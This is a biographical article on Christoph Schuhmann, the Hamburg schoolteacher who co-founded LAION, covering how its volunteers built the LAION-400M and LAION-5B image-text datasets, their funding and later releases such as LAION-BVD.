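# Christoph Schuhmann: from Hamburg schoolteacher to founder of LAION

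## The teacher before LAION

Christoph Schuhmann is a German schoolteacher who in 2021 co-founded LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, a nonprofit that gathers training material for AI models and gives it away. Its largest image collection is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with text describing the picture. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on part of that list, and Google has acknowledged using LAION's data for its generators Imagen and Parti.

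Companies with paid staff normally build collections on that scale, and the contrast drew journalists to Schuhmann. In April 2023 Bloomberg profiled him as a man who taught physics and computer science to teenagers and built the world's biggest free AI training dataset on the side. The Japan Times and Gulf News also carried the article. Later that year *Fortune* magazine put LAION on a list of fifty companies driving progress in AI. In a podcast interview from late November 2023, Altitude Accelerator's *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman Has GRAVE Implications*, Schuhmann called this "crazy" because he was a high school teacher and made no money from LAION.

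### Teaching and acting

Several people besides Schuhmann have said that he taught. The Bloomberg profile gives his subjects, and LAION's *Team* page lists a "background in physics and computer science", though LAION is not really an independent source on its own founder. Jenia Jitsev, who leads a machine-learning lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and co-founded LAION with him, also called him a high school teacher in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, an interview from March 2023. None of these accounts gives the name of his school or the date he started. The best evidence for a date is Schuhmann's remark to Altitude Accelerator that he was "just a high school teacher" when he began reading about AI some five to seven years earlier, which would mean he was teaching by 2018 at the latest.

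He also said in that interview that he had tenure, though his word is the only source for this. A tenured teacher in Germany is usually a civil servant for life, whom the state can dismiss only on narrow grounds. Schuhmann described his salary as neither very good nor bad and himself as "pretty much carefree" about money, and said he spent 90% of his free time on LAION. If his account is right, it partly explains how he could put years into a project that paid him nothing.

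His acting background is less well documented. The Gulf News profile calls him a "trained actor" but gives no drama school, stage or film work, or dates. The reporter interviewed him at length and presumably got the description from him.

Jitsev, a close colleague, described Schuhmann in 2023 as campaigning for AI in school education in Hamburg. Jitsev did not say what the campaigning involved or whether it began before LAION. The account suggests that Schuhmann's interest in AI and his day job were connected.

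### *Schools of Trust*

Before LAION, Schuhmann's most substantial public work was *Schools of Trust*, a documentary about schools. An online directory of self-directed education says it follows two young men, a business administration student and a teacher, who set off with a camera. They first ask whether there are any schools where children like to learn. They also ask where children can follow their curiosity undisturbed and what happens when adults let children be themselves.

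The directory credits Schuhmann as director. It does not specify which of the two men he is, but given his profession he is presumably the teacher. LAION calls him the film's producer, and *Videos*, from the European Democratic Education Community (EUDEC), an umbrella group for such schools, refers to "directors" in the plural. One person could easily have done both jobs in a production this small, so the credits need not conflict, but they don't show how the two men divided the work.

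The listings give no release year, but the directory last updated its entry in September 2018, so the film existed by then, nearly three years before LAION. According to a screening description printed by Common House, a British venue, the pair spent more than two years visiting 20 schools in five countries on three continents, and cut over 70 hours of material to one hour. Counting back from September 2018, they must have been travelling by 2016.

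What they went to see was democratic schools. At such a school classes are voluntary and pupils decide how to spend their day, within rules that the school community makes for itself. Pupils and teachers have an equal voice in those decisions, usually at a regular school meeting. Much of the footage comes from one of them, the Kapriole, and a former pupil came to the Common House screening to talk about how the film had portrayed it. (The Kapriole is a place the two men filmed. Nothing connects it with Schuhmann's own teaching.)

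They also interviewed parents, teachers and researchers. EUDEC's list includes Peter Gray, an American psychologist who studies how children learn through play; the Danish family therapist Jesper Juul; André Stern, a writer who never went to school; and the German neurobiologist Gerald Hüther. It also includes Manfred Spitzer, a psychiatrist well known in Germany for his warnings about children and screens. He is a more surprising choice for a film by a future advocate of AI in schools.

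The film's title and questions lean heavily towards the idea that children learn willingly when adults trust them to, and Schuhmann very likely found that idea attractive, since he spent two years on the film. But the descriptions are publicity for a film by two people, and they do not record what either man concluded. A tenured post in Germany generally means an ordinary school with a set curriculum and grades, so Schuhmann probably taught in a different kind of classroom from the ones he filmed. He has since expressed a somewhat similar attitude when talking about AI, saying that he expects both parenting and AI to go well if people stay open-minded and keep trying.

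### Following AI from outside

Schuhmann first followed AI as a spectator. Everything known about this stage comes from his own recollections, mostly in the Altitude Accelerator interview. He said that when he started to read about the field, "5-6, seven years ago", Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were like idols to him because they were starting OpenAI. Counting back from November 2023, that was between 2016 and 2018. Elsewhere in the interview he seems to say that he followed OpenAI from its founding in December 2015. The transcript is full of errors (it turns "OpenAI" into "open my eye"), so the exact year is uncertain.

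OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took a large investment from Microsoft. Schuhmann said he was a little disappointed by the turn to profit, although he understood the reasons.

Schuhmann also learned from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made neural networks work. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. Schuhmann recalled watching Hinton's lectures on YouTube whenever a new one appeared. (He has since disagreed sharply with Hinton about what governments should do about AI.) None of this was formal training in machine learning, and he has not claimed it was. His background in physics and computer science let him follow such lectures, but he had no position in the field and said he would never have dreamed of becoming part of it.

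By the start of 2021 he was spending time on a chat server for AI enthusiasts, according to the profile in Gulf News. That January OpenAI announced two models, DALL-E and CLIP.

### What OpenAI had, and what it kept

DALL-E produced pictures from written descriptions, so a user could ask for a pink chicken sitting on a sofa and get one. It worked much like OpenAI's existing language models, which predict a text one small piece at a time. OpenAI first trained a separate network to compress a picture into a grid of 1,024 codes, each standing for a small patch of the image. DALL-E then took the description and predicted the codes one after another, as if they were the next words in the sentence, and the separate network turned the finished grid back into a picture.

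To learn this, a model needs image-text pairs, which are pictures with words that describe them. It needs a great many, because people can ask for almost anything. There are probably few photographs of pink chickens on sofas, so the model has to learn from other pictures what chickens look like, how "pink" changes an object's appearance and how things sit on a sofa, and then combine these. Every object, style and arrangement has to appear often enough, and alongside enough different things, for the model to distinguish it from whatever else is in the frame.

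Older image-recognition systems learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand, which kept collections small. Training on pictures and ordinary text together made careful labelling less necessary. Jitsev told Helmholtz that the text could be inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, provided there was enough of it. Jitsev also said that entirely new abilities appear suddenly once models and datasets grow large enough. Researchers still argue about how sudden these jumps are, since some depend on the method of measurement. It is much less controversial that performance improves with more data, and that was enough to make a very large dataset worth having.

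CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture, but it does not draw pictures itself. One of its two neural networks turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so a picture and a caption whose arrows point the same way score close to 1. In training, CLIP takes a batch of N pairs and scores every picture against every caption, which gives N² scores. Only N of these belong to true pairs. The training adjusts both networks to raise those N scores and lower the other N² − N, then repeats this with new batches until it has worked through the whole collection many times.

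A model trained this way can sort pictures into categories that nobody labelled for it. Mehdi Cherti, a colleague of Jitsev's at Jülich and another of LAION's founding members, gave Helmholtz the example of telling apart 100,000 plant species. The older method required hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled photographs of each plant, which do not exist for rare plants. With a model like CLIP, a few may be enough. Sometimes none are needed, since one can write a caption for each species and see which scores highest. The same scoring lets anyone collecting pictures from the web automatically discard those with unrelated captions.

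OpenAI released CLIP's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone could download and run the model, but it did not release the training data. According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the 2022 paper on LAION's largest image collection, OpenAI had trained its high-performing CLIP models on 400 million private samples. The next-largest collection that LAION's team knew of before building its own was YFCC, with 100 million images and videos. OpenAI had also trained a version of CLIP on 15 million samples from YFCC, less than 4% as many as in the private set. Outsiders could compare their own work with that version.

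Outsiders in early 2021 could therefore use CLIP but could not inspect its training data or train a rival model on it. They could do even less with DALL-E, because OpenAI did not release the image-generating model. LAION told Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, that the announcement of DALL-E particularly spurred its work.

### Where volunteers could find data, and each other

The raw material for a public collection already existed. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, runs software that automatically visits web pages and saves copies, and it offers the archive to anyone for free. It saves mostly HTML, the code behind a page. For each picture on a page, that code contains the picture's address and often a short description, called alternative text, which website owners add for blind readers or for when the picture fails to load. Together, the address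 and description form a rough image-text pair. A program can extract millions of these pairs from the archive without anyone looking at the pictures. The pairs therefore include whatever people put online, including captions that are wrong or only advertise something, and pictures that should never have been there.

Computing power was harder to get. Cherti said that training even a comparatively small model of this kind easily takes 300,000 hours on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. That is over 34 years. Gathering links takes far less computing power, which helps explain why people without a laboratory could more realistically build a dataset than a model.

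The people met on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. A Discord "server" is a shared space with channels for different subjects, and anyone with the link to an open server can join and start talking. AI enthusiasts had already formed an open research group, EleutherAI, this way. Connor Leahy, one of its co-founders, recalled in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* that it started in 2020, when he was stuck at home in the pandemic and spending time on a machine-learning server. EleutherAI set out to make an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year.

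Such work starts very informally, as Schuhmann described it in the Altitude Accelerator interview. Someone wakes up with an idea and mentions it to whoever is online. If people like it, one of them builds a rough first version and others join in. A member who has access to a supercomputer through a university may offer some of its time. Nobody has to write an application or ask a professor, and a high school student may end up working with a Google developer. Schuhmann was speaking as an enthusiast, and about LAION's server in late 2023, when it nominally had more than 20,000 members, of whom perhaps one or two hundred contributed regularly. But Jitsev, who has a laboratory and a supercomputer to work with, also remembered finding fellow enthusiasts, including Schuhmann, very quickly over the internet after DALL-E appeared. Schuhmann attributes his own entry largely to timing, saying he happened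 to be there when it was easy to become an integral part of the community.

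## How a volunteer project became LAION in 2021

LAION began as an attempt to copy DALL-E. The programmer Phil Wang wrote an open version, DALLE-pytorch, based on OpenAI's published description, and put the code online. A community of enthusiasts formed around the code, and *LAION-5B* later thanked Wang for inspiring the team and helping to create its community.

The code was useless without image-text pairs to train on. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the post announcing LAION's first large collection, Schuhmann (2021) estimated that the biggest open datasets had around 10 million pairs. He thought this was enough to train exciting models but not the best ones. YFCC was nominally larger, but its text often had little to do with the pictures.

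Schuhmann met two of his co-founders on the Discord server for AI enthusiasts, and the group opened its own server in March 2021, according to *LAION Roars*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Within a few weeks they had 3 million image-text pairs, Gulf News reported. The first version of Conceptual Captions, an established public collection, had as many. Aran Komatsuzaki, a researcher at Georgia Tech and a member of EleutherAI, led this early effort, which the volunteers called crawling@home.

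Schuhmann announced LAION-400M, which contained 413 million unique pairs, on 20 August 2021, about five months after the new server opened. The Gulf News profile gives the interval as three months, perhaps counting from the start of large-scale crawling. In November, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), a short paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, described the method and a first test.

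### From web page to image-text pair

The volunteers used Common Crawl's metadata files, which include the links and image tags on each page, because a program can read them much faster than the full HTML. Their script looked for image tags with alternative text and copied that text and the image's address. The pages dated from 2014 to 2021.

The script then downloaded each picture from its host website. It discarded any pair whose text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. To avoid duplicates, it used a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen. Such a filter saves a great deal of memory and never misses a repeated item, but it sometimes flags a new item as a repeat, so a few good pairs are lost. LAION's filter checked the address and the text together, so the same picture at two addresses still counted twice.

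CLIP scored the pairs that remained. With *a* for the picture's list of numbers and *b* for the text's, the cosine similarity is:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

As an invented example with lists of only three numbers, suppose CLIP turns a photo of a dog in the snow into (2, 1, 2), the caption "dog playing in snow" into (2, −2, 1) and the caption "free shipping on all orders" into (2, 1, −2). Each list has a length of 3, since its squares add up to 9. For the first caption, the products add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. For the second, they add up to 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the score is 1/9, or about 0.11. The script dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, so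 it would have kept the first caption and dropped the second.

Even good captions usually score well below 1, so a threshold of 0.3 is stricter than it may seem. The group tried different values and checked how well the texts fitted the pictures. Pairs scoring 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed fine too, but Schuhmann said they chose 0.3 to be conservative. Further automatic steps labelled pornography and tried to remove illegal material.

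LAION published the result as a table of about 50 gigabytes. Each row gives a picture's web address, text, score and dimensions, along with a Creative Commons licence if the script found one. LAION also released the lists of numbers that CLIP had produced, which let people search the collection by meaning without downloading it. The group did not release the pictures, but kept a 10-terabyte version with shrunken copies for internal use. Schuhmann told everyone else to download the pictures themselves "due to licensing issues".

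### How volunteers shared the work

The group had no data centre, so it divided the job among many computers. A central server, called the tracker, kept a list of Common Crawl files and assigned one to each volunteer's machine. The machine processed its file, sent the results to a collecting server and then received another file.

At first each machine did every step, which wasted hardware. Downloading pictures needs a good internet connection and an ordinary processor, while CLIP runs much faster on a graphics processor. The group split the work so that some machines only downloaded and others only scored. With 100 small download workers and one machine with an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, the system added up to 25 million pairs a day. At that speed, collecting 400 million would take 16 days.

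This much downloading also led website operators and automatic security tools to send abuse alerts, partly because neighbouring Common Crawl files often contained the same addresses and several workers were requesting the same pictures at once. The group reduced the problem by having the tracker assign files in random order and by sharing one central Bloom filter among all the workers.

Schuhmann thanked a Reddit community of data hoarders, an archiving group called the-eye and LAION's own members for running the workers. He also thanked friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with". That may be a joke, but it suggests that some members borrowed any computer they could.

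### How good the data was

The group checked 3,456 pairs by hand and counted three bad captions, or less than 0.1%. This figure is hard to rely on because Schuhmann did not define a bad caption and the people who built the filter also checked it. *LAION-5B* later acknowledged that the small version of CLIP the group used may have let through weakly matched pairs and removed some good ones.

For the November paper, Schuhmann and colleagues trained DALLE-pytorch on about 7.2 million of the pairs for one pass on one consumer graphics card. They judged the pictures good enough to show that training worked. However, the model generated 128 pictures for each caption and CLIP selected the best eight, which makes any generator look better. The test showed that the data could train an image generator, but it was too small to show whether the data could train one as good as DALL-E.

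Much stronger evidence came in 2022, when LAION's team trained its own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M and compared them with OpenAI's, which had also learned from about 400 million pairs. In one test, the models sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories without first seeing any labelled examples. LAION's smallest model got 62.9% right and OpenAI's got 63.3%. For the largest models, the scores were 72.8% and 75.6%. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs people took in their own homes specially for testing. There, LAION's largest model scored 59.9% and OpenAI's scored 69.0%. The volunteers' dataset had come close to matching OpenAI's private one, but it still fell short for larger models.

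OpenAI and LAION also chose their pairs differently, which may account for some of the gap. OpenAI searched for text matching roughly 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). This kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. LAION took any pairs from Common Crawl that passed a CLIP filter. The same textbook describes LAION's datasets as the most common open substitute for OpenAI's data.

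LAION still depended on OpenAI's model to filter its pictures, so any bias in OpenAI's private data could affect which ones LAION kept. Jitsev told Helmholtz that the filter was certainly one reason for the good results. Later tests showed that the approach also works without the filter, but the models perform less well. Jitsev thought more data might make up for that.

### Becoming a registered association

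The group held the founding meeting of its association on 7 July 2021, six weeks before it released LAION-400M. The crawling was already under way by then, so the project was several months older than the association. The meeting date comes from LG Hamburg (2024), a judgment by Hamburg's regional court in a photographer's lawsuit against LAION.

An association becomes an e.V. only when a local court enters it in the register of associations, which can take weeks or months after the founding meeting. The date of LAION's entry is less clear than that of its meeting. The photographer disputed that LAION was in the register when it copied his picture in the second half of 2021, during work on the larger LAION-5B. LAION has since registered. Its *PRIVACY POLICY* names LAION e.V., at an address in Hamburg, as the body responsible for the website, so the register is presumably Hamburg's.

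The group probably formed an e.V. for practical reasons. Unlike a Discord server, a registered association can own property, sign contracts, open a bank account, rent servers and accept donations in its own name, and its members do not normally have to pay its debts. In his August post, Schuhmann asked readers for money and computing time and mentioned a crowdfunding campaign, so the group had a use for a legal body.

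The form also suited LAION's stated aims. It told the court that it was a charitable association of researchers whose task was to develop self-learning algorithms and make them available to the public. The photographer objected that its statutes mentioned only the "promotion" of research, which he considered different from doing research. The distinction matters because German copyright law gives research organisations more freedom to copy material for automated analysis. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, an appeal court accepted in December 2025 that LAION was a non-commercial research association, though a further appeal is pending.

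### The people Schuhmann worked with

*LAION-5B* ends with the fullest account of who did what, a list of contributions that the authors wrote themselves. The list covers the larger dataset of 2022, but that dataset grew directly out of the work of 2021.

Richard Vencu is LAION's engineering lead, with a background in AI, automation and electronics. He designed the system that connected the workers, made the download scripts faster, set up the cloud servers and worked on scoring pairs with graphics processors. He was also affiliated with Gentec Data, a company with a Romanian email address that Schuhmann named as one of three sponsors of LAION-400M, so Vencu probably helped bring in some of the project's early support.

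LAION released the addresses of pictures but not the pictures themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model first had to download hundreds of millions of files from across the web. Romain Beaumont wrote a program, img2dataset, that downloads the pictures, shrinks them and packs them with their captions in a format suitable for training. It can fetch 100 million pictures in 20 hours on a single well-connected computer, so all of LAION-400M takes a little over three days. Beaumont also built clip-retrieval, which lets people search the collection with words or a picture. For LAION-5B he advised on how to scale up the filtering and ran the final preparation of the data. In the 2021 paper he gave LAION as his only affiliation.

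Jenia Jitsev, the scientific lead, has a background in neuroscience and computer science. Jitsev planned experiments, supervised the research, helped write the papers and obtained computing time and storage. The computing time and storage were especially valuable. Volunteers could score pictures with gaming cards, but training the versions of CLIP described above took between 128 and 400 professional graphics processors running together. Jitsev's laboratory at Jülich got LAION's members access to JUWELS, the centre's supercomputer, and showed them how to use it. Without this help, LAION would have had far more trouble showing that its data was good.

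Several others had smaller or less well-documented roles:

- Robert Kaczmarczyk, a medical researcher at the Technical University of Munich, ran DALL-E training experiments and coordinated the writing of the 2022 paper.
- Mehdi Cherti, from Jitsev's laboratory, tested the CLIP models.
- Theo Coombes, a programmer and one of the first contributors, built the earliest versions of the worker system. His colleagues wrote that without his enthusiasm the project "might never have taken off".
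- Aarush Katta, also a programmer, trained a model that detects watermarks.
- Jan Ebert appears on some lists of founders, but neither dataset paper names him as an author.

### Who counts as a founder

Lists of LAION's founders differ. LAION's team page lists five people as founders and three other people as "founding members". Falling Walls' 2023 profile, *LAION*, lists seven founding members. An online encyclopedia's article on LAION names eight founders and leaves out Beaumont. The last column of the table shows who signed the LAION-400M paper.

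| Person | LAION | Falling Walls | Online encyclopedia | Author of LAION-400M paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph Schuhmann | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jenia Jitsev | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Richard Vencu | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Kaczmarczyk | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Romain Beaumont | Founder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mehdi Cherti | Founding member | Yes | Yes | No |
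| Theo Coombes | Founding member | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aarush Katta | Founding member | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jan Ebert | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | Member | No | No | Yes |
| Clayton Mullis | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "founder", which can mean someone who took part in the legal founding on 7 July 2021 or someone who helped start the work. The minutes of the founding meeting would settle who the legal founders were. LAION submitted them to the court, but the judges' account of the founding gives no names. If founders are the people who helped start the work, leaving out Beaumont looks like a mistake, since LAION and Falling Walls both include him and his software was part of the first release. Komatsuzaki is a harder case because he led the crawl that LAION-400M grew out of and co-authored the paper, yet none of the lists calls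 him a founder.

Press coverage has mostly reduced this group effort to one man. The headline of Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) suggests that the database was Schuhmann's own, although the article says that he "helped found" LAION and worked with other volunteers. The LAION-400M paper lists nine people, including some with ties to a company, two universities and a supercomputing centre, which fits the article's text much better than its headline. The list leaves out most of those who lent their computers.

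Still, Schuhmann seems to have been the leader of the nine contributors. His name comes first on both dataset papers, and in machine learning the first author has usually done the most work. He also wrote the announcement of LAION-400M. In the list of contributions to *LAION-5B*, his colleagues credit him with leading the project and building the first working versions of most of its parts, including the CLIP filter. Others then turned these into systems that could process billions of pictures.

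## His role at LAION from 2022 to today

LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset 14 times the size of LAION-400M, on 31 March 2022, seven months after the earlier release. The volunteers filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, using much the same method as for LAION-400M. They started with more than 50 billion images and discarded about 90% of them.

The main change was language. LAION-400M had only English captions, whereas LAION-5B has three parts:

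- 2.32 billion pairs with English text
- 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages, led by Russian (10.6% of this part) and French (7.4%)
- 1.27 billion pairs whose language the software could not identify, often because the text was only the name of a product or place

The group lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for English. It used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26 for everything else. Before this, the largest multilingual collection the team knew of had about 36 million samples, all from Wikipedia.

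Training on more data improved the team's models. In *LAION-5B*, their largest version of CLIP, trained on the English part of the dataset, correctly classified 75.2% of the ImageNet photographs, almost closing the gap with OpenAI's model. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, LAION's score rose 5.6 points to 65.5%, still 3.5 points below OpenAI's.

The extra data helped only when training went on long enough. When two large models were each trained on 13 billion images, counting repeats, the larger dataset gave almost no advantage. At 34 billion images, it was ahead by 1.5 percentage points. To benefit from billions of pairs, a group therefore also needed a supercomputer.

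LAION had access to a supercomputer through Jülich. Training the largest model on LAION-400M took 400 graphics processors 88 hours, which would be about four years' work for a single processor. Cherti's figure of 300,000 processor hours for a comparatively small model is much higher, and may include repeated runs. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German public body, provided the time on JUWELS Booster, the part of Jülich's machine built for this kind of work.

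### Stable Diffusion and LAION-Aesthetics

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B in stages. Each training step adjusted the network's numbers once, after it had processed a batch of examples. The first 237,000 steps used small pictures from the English part of the dataset, and the next 194,000 used larger pictures from a high-resolution subset. The remaining 905,000 steps, about two thirds of the total, used pictures that LAION's software had rated as attractive.

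Those ratings came from LAION-Aesthetics, and Schuhmann is the only author listed for it on LAION's *Blog*. Its very simple model predicted how attractive people would find a picture by multiplying each number that CLIP produces for the picture by a weight and adding up the results. Applying the model to LAION-5B gave a subset of 120 million images.

Pictures that scored well therefore strongly influenced what Stable Diffusion learned to draw. Apart from his leadership of LAION-5B, this is probably the work by Schuhmann that most directly affected what users of image generators saw.

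### Two awards

*LAION-5B* won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022. Helmholtz Research Field Information congratulated Cherti and Jitsev, who work at a Helmholtz centre, in *JSC Researchers Receive Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022* (2023), but Schuhmann is listed first among the paper's sixteen authors. He and five others are credited as equal first contributors.

The following year LAION won the Falling Walls Science Breakthrough of the Year award in the category Science and Innovation Management. Falling Walls lists Schuhmann with Vencu, Beaumont, Kaczmarczyk and Jitsev. The category suits LAION, because its volunteers had, unusually, organised themselves to apply mostly existing methods to billions of pictures and then given away the result.

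### How independent was LAION?

Schuhmann told Bloomberg in 2023 that he had not profited from LAION and did not want to. In the version printed by Gulf News, he said he had "rejected job offers from all different kinds of companies" because he wanted LAION to stay independent. He did not name the companies, so his word is the only evidence for the offers. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* describes the contributors as unpaid, which supports what he said about pay, but LAION's team wrote it and it covers only that dataset.

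LAION accepted what the profile describes as a one-off donation in 2021 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who wanted to start an open-source AI business, joined the Discord chat and offered to pay for computing power unconditionally. The members thought he was a crank. About four weeks later, they got access to cloud graphics processors that, by Schuhmann's account, would normally have cost around $9,000 or $10,000.

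Mostaque's company, Stability AI, later trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two LAION researchers. By spring 2023, it was seeking a $4 billion valuation.

The companies probably gave more than these sums suggest. In the 2022 paper, Schuhmann and his co-authors thanked Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support", which seems to mean more than a single donation and one batch of computing time. The launch post for *LAION-5B* also lists a third sponsor, Doodlebot, which provided computing resources. Slides on Speaker Deck about reproducing CLIP list a Stability AI cluster with 5,408 professional graphics processors alongside JUWELS Booster, which had 3,744. Schuhmann's figure of $10,000 may therefore cover only Stability AI's early help.

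None of this shows that Stability AI controlled LAION. The two researchers may just have wanted a salary, which LAION could not offer. LAION also released the data to everyone, including Stability AI's competitors, and a company buying influence would presumably have wanted something its rivals could not download. But Stability AI's support was clearly in its own commercial interest, even if it came without conditions, because the company needed a very large dataset and got one for far less than it would have cost to build with paid staff.

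LAION also had little control over its sponsor. When it released LAION-5B, it advised against using the data for finished products, and the datasheet warns that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models trained on the unmodified dataset into production. Stability AI, one of the two sponsors named in that datasheet, built its main product on the data. The company said that it had used a curated subset and tried to remove adult content with LAION's filter, so it could argue that it had not used the unmodified dataset. In any case, LAION's advice was not binding, and it had published its table of links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use.

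Schuhmann's claim is therefore more convincing about himself than about LAION. There is no sign that he made money from the project or worked for a company that used it. But LAION relied on companies and public institutions for most of what volunteers could not provide.

### What an organisational lead does

LAION lists Schuhmann's current title as "Organizational Lead / Founder" but doesn't describe the job. In a November 2023 interview with Altitude Accelerator, he said the nonprofit at the centre of LAION was little more than a mailbox and a small bank account. He said most of the work happened on the Discord server, where at most 1% of the members contributed regularly.

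The valuable resources LAION used belonged to other institutions. Schuhmann gave the example of someone's friend who has a grant for 500,000 hours of GPU time on a supercomputer. LAION then has to find someone who can run the training and introduce them to each other. That would be enough time to train the largest LAION-400M model about fourteen times, so one such introduction could matter far more than LAION's own money.

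An organisational lead in a group like this has no employees and very little money, so he has to know who has an idea, who can write the code and who has computing time, and persuade them to work together. Even then, LAION could train large models only when another institution had spare computing time.

Schuhmann also did technical work, usually at the start of a project. For LAION-5B he built early versions of the filters for unsafe pictures and watermarks, and he worked on automatic captions. Schuhmann and other members ran more than 100 experiments with BLIP, a model that describes pictures. They had it write at least 40 captions for each picture and used two versions of CLIP to choose the best. In a preliminary test, people rated these captions 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 for captions written by humans. The group later used this general approach to caption 600 million pictures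 and called the result LAION-COCO.

### From pictures to voices and video

The table shows the later releases for which LAION's blog names Schuhmann as an author.

| Release | Contents | Schuhmann's place in the list of authors |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 120 million pictures rated as attractive | Only author |
| LAION-COCO | 600 million machine-written captions | First of five |
| Laion translated | 3 billion captions translated into English | Last of four |
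| OIG | 43 million instructions for training chatbots | Last, after four people and a company team |
| Open Empathic | A project on emotionally intelligent AI | First of three |
| LAION-BVD | 80 million videos | Sixth of twelve |
| LAION-Audio-XL and CLAP2 | A sound and text collection, with five models | Fifth of seven |

Schuhmann led or started several of the earlier projects, but on the two 2026 papers he is in the middle of the author list, after the main contributors and before the supervisors, who usually come last. This suggests he played a smaller part in the research, though he could still have played a large part in organising it.

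LAION made OIG (Open Instruction Generalist) with the companies Ontocord and Together. With it, LAION expanded from pictures into chatbots, which need examples of instructions and good answers. Schuhmann's Hugging Face profile also lists him as a member of OpenAssistant, LAION's project to build an open chat assistant, though membership alone does not show how much he contributed.

His interest then seems to have moved towards emotion and speech. He helped launch Open Empathic, and LAION later worked with Intel on EmoNet, a set of open tools for AI that recognises emotions. LAION signed the EmoNet announcement as a group, without crediting individuals. In June 2026 Schuhmann, who trained as an actor, was publishing and updating collections of voice-acting data on Hugging Face. He also belonged to the LAION Voice and VoiceNet groups there.

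### LAION-BVD

LAION's largest recent release is the Big Video Dataset, or LAION-BVD, from August 2026. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) describes a process that again begins with Common Crawl. The team found 4.7 billion possible video addresses and kept the 1.3 billion that led to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and succeeded with about 80 million.

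The downloads ran on 2,000 virtual servers and used a residential proxy network, which routes requests through ordinary home internet connections and makes automated downloads harder for websites to recognise and limit. One co-author works at the company Wynd Labs, and LAION thanked GRASS, a network associated with it, for access to its data infrastructure. LAION still needed help from businesses, although the project also had German and EU research funding and used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy.

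LAION has given two figures for the total length of the videos. In late August, the project page (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, *LAION Big Video Dataset*) and the download page (LAION, *Dataset Versions*) both gave 10 million hours. The current paper gives 13.5 million. Both figures refer to the same 80 million videos, so the dataset did not grow. The project page also cites the paper under an earlier title containing "10-Million-Hour", so the team had revised the figure in the paper but not yet updated the website.

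The higher number is almost certainly right. The videos last 10.1 minutes on average, so 80 million of them run for about 13.5 million hours. A total of 10 million hours would require an average of 7.5 minutes. It is unclear why the team first arrived at the lower figure.

Even 10 million hours would be far more than the 760,000 or so in InternVid, previously the largest open collection of videos with text. To compare the quality of the two collections, the team trained a model on 10 million LAION-BVD clips and tested it against one that InternVid's creators had trained on 10 million InternVid clips. In tests of recognising actions and matching videos with descriptions, the LAION-BVD model averaged 61.3 points and the InternVid model 58.0.

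LAION's announcement reports that 3.3-point gap, but it makes the new dataset look a little too good. InternVid's creators had improved their published results by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the CLIP model it started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for both models, the gap fell to 2.1 points. However, they tried five mixtures for their own model and only one for InternVid's, which may still have favoured LAION-BVD slightly.

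The clips for these tests came from 2.4 million videos, or 3% of the collection, and software wrote the captions. The team checked 134 captions by hand and judged 79% accurate, with major errors in 2%. The results are good evidence that the videos are useful for training, but the team has not tested this for models that generate video.

LAION was also more careful about access than it had been with LAION-5B. Anyone can download the links and captions, but research institutions must accept LAION's terms to get the raw videos. LAION allows only non-commercial research use.

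LAION-Audio-XL and CLAP2 apply the approach of LAION-5B to sound. LAION-Audio-XL is a large collection of web recordings paired with text, and CLAP2 is a family of five models that score how well a description fits a recording, much as CLIP does for pictures. Gijs Wijngaard, a researcher in Jitsev's laboratory, is the first author.

### Does he still teach?

Schuhmann called himself a tenured high school teacher in late November 2023. He may have left teaching or reduced his hours since then. His entry on LAION's team page gives no current employer, but the page is about people's work for LAION, so the omission doesn't indicate whether he still teaches.

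## His case for open AI and the case against it

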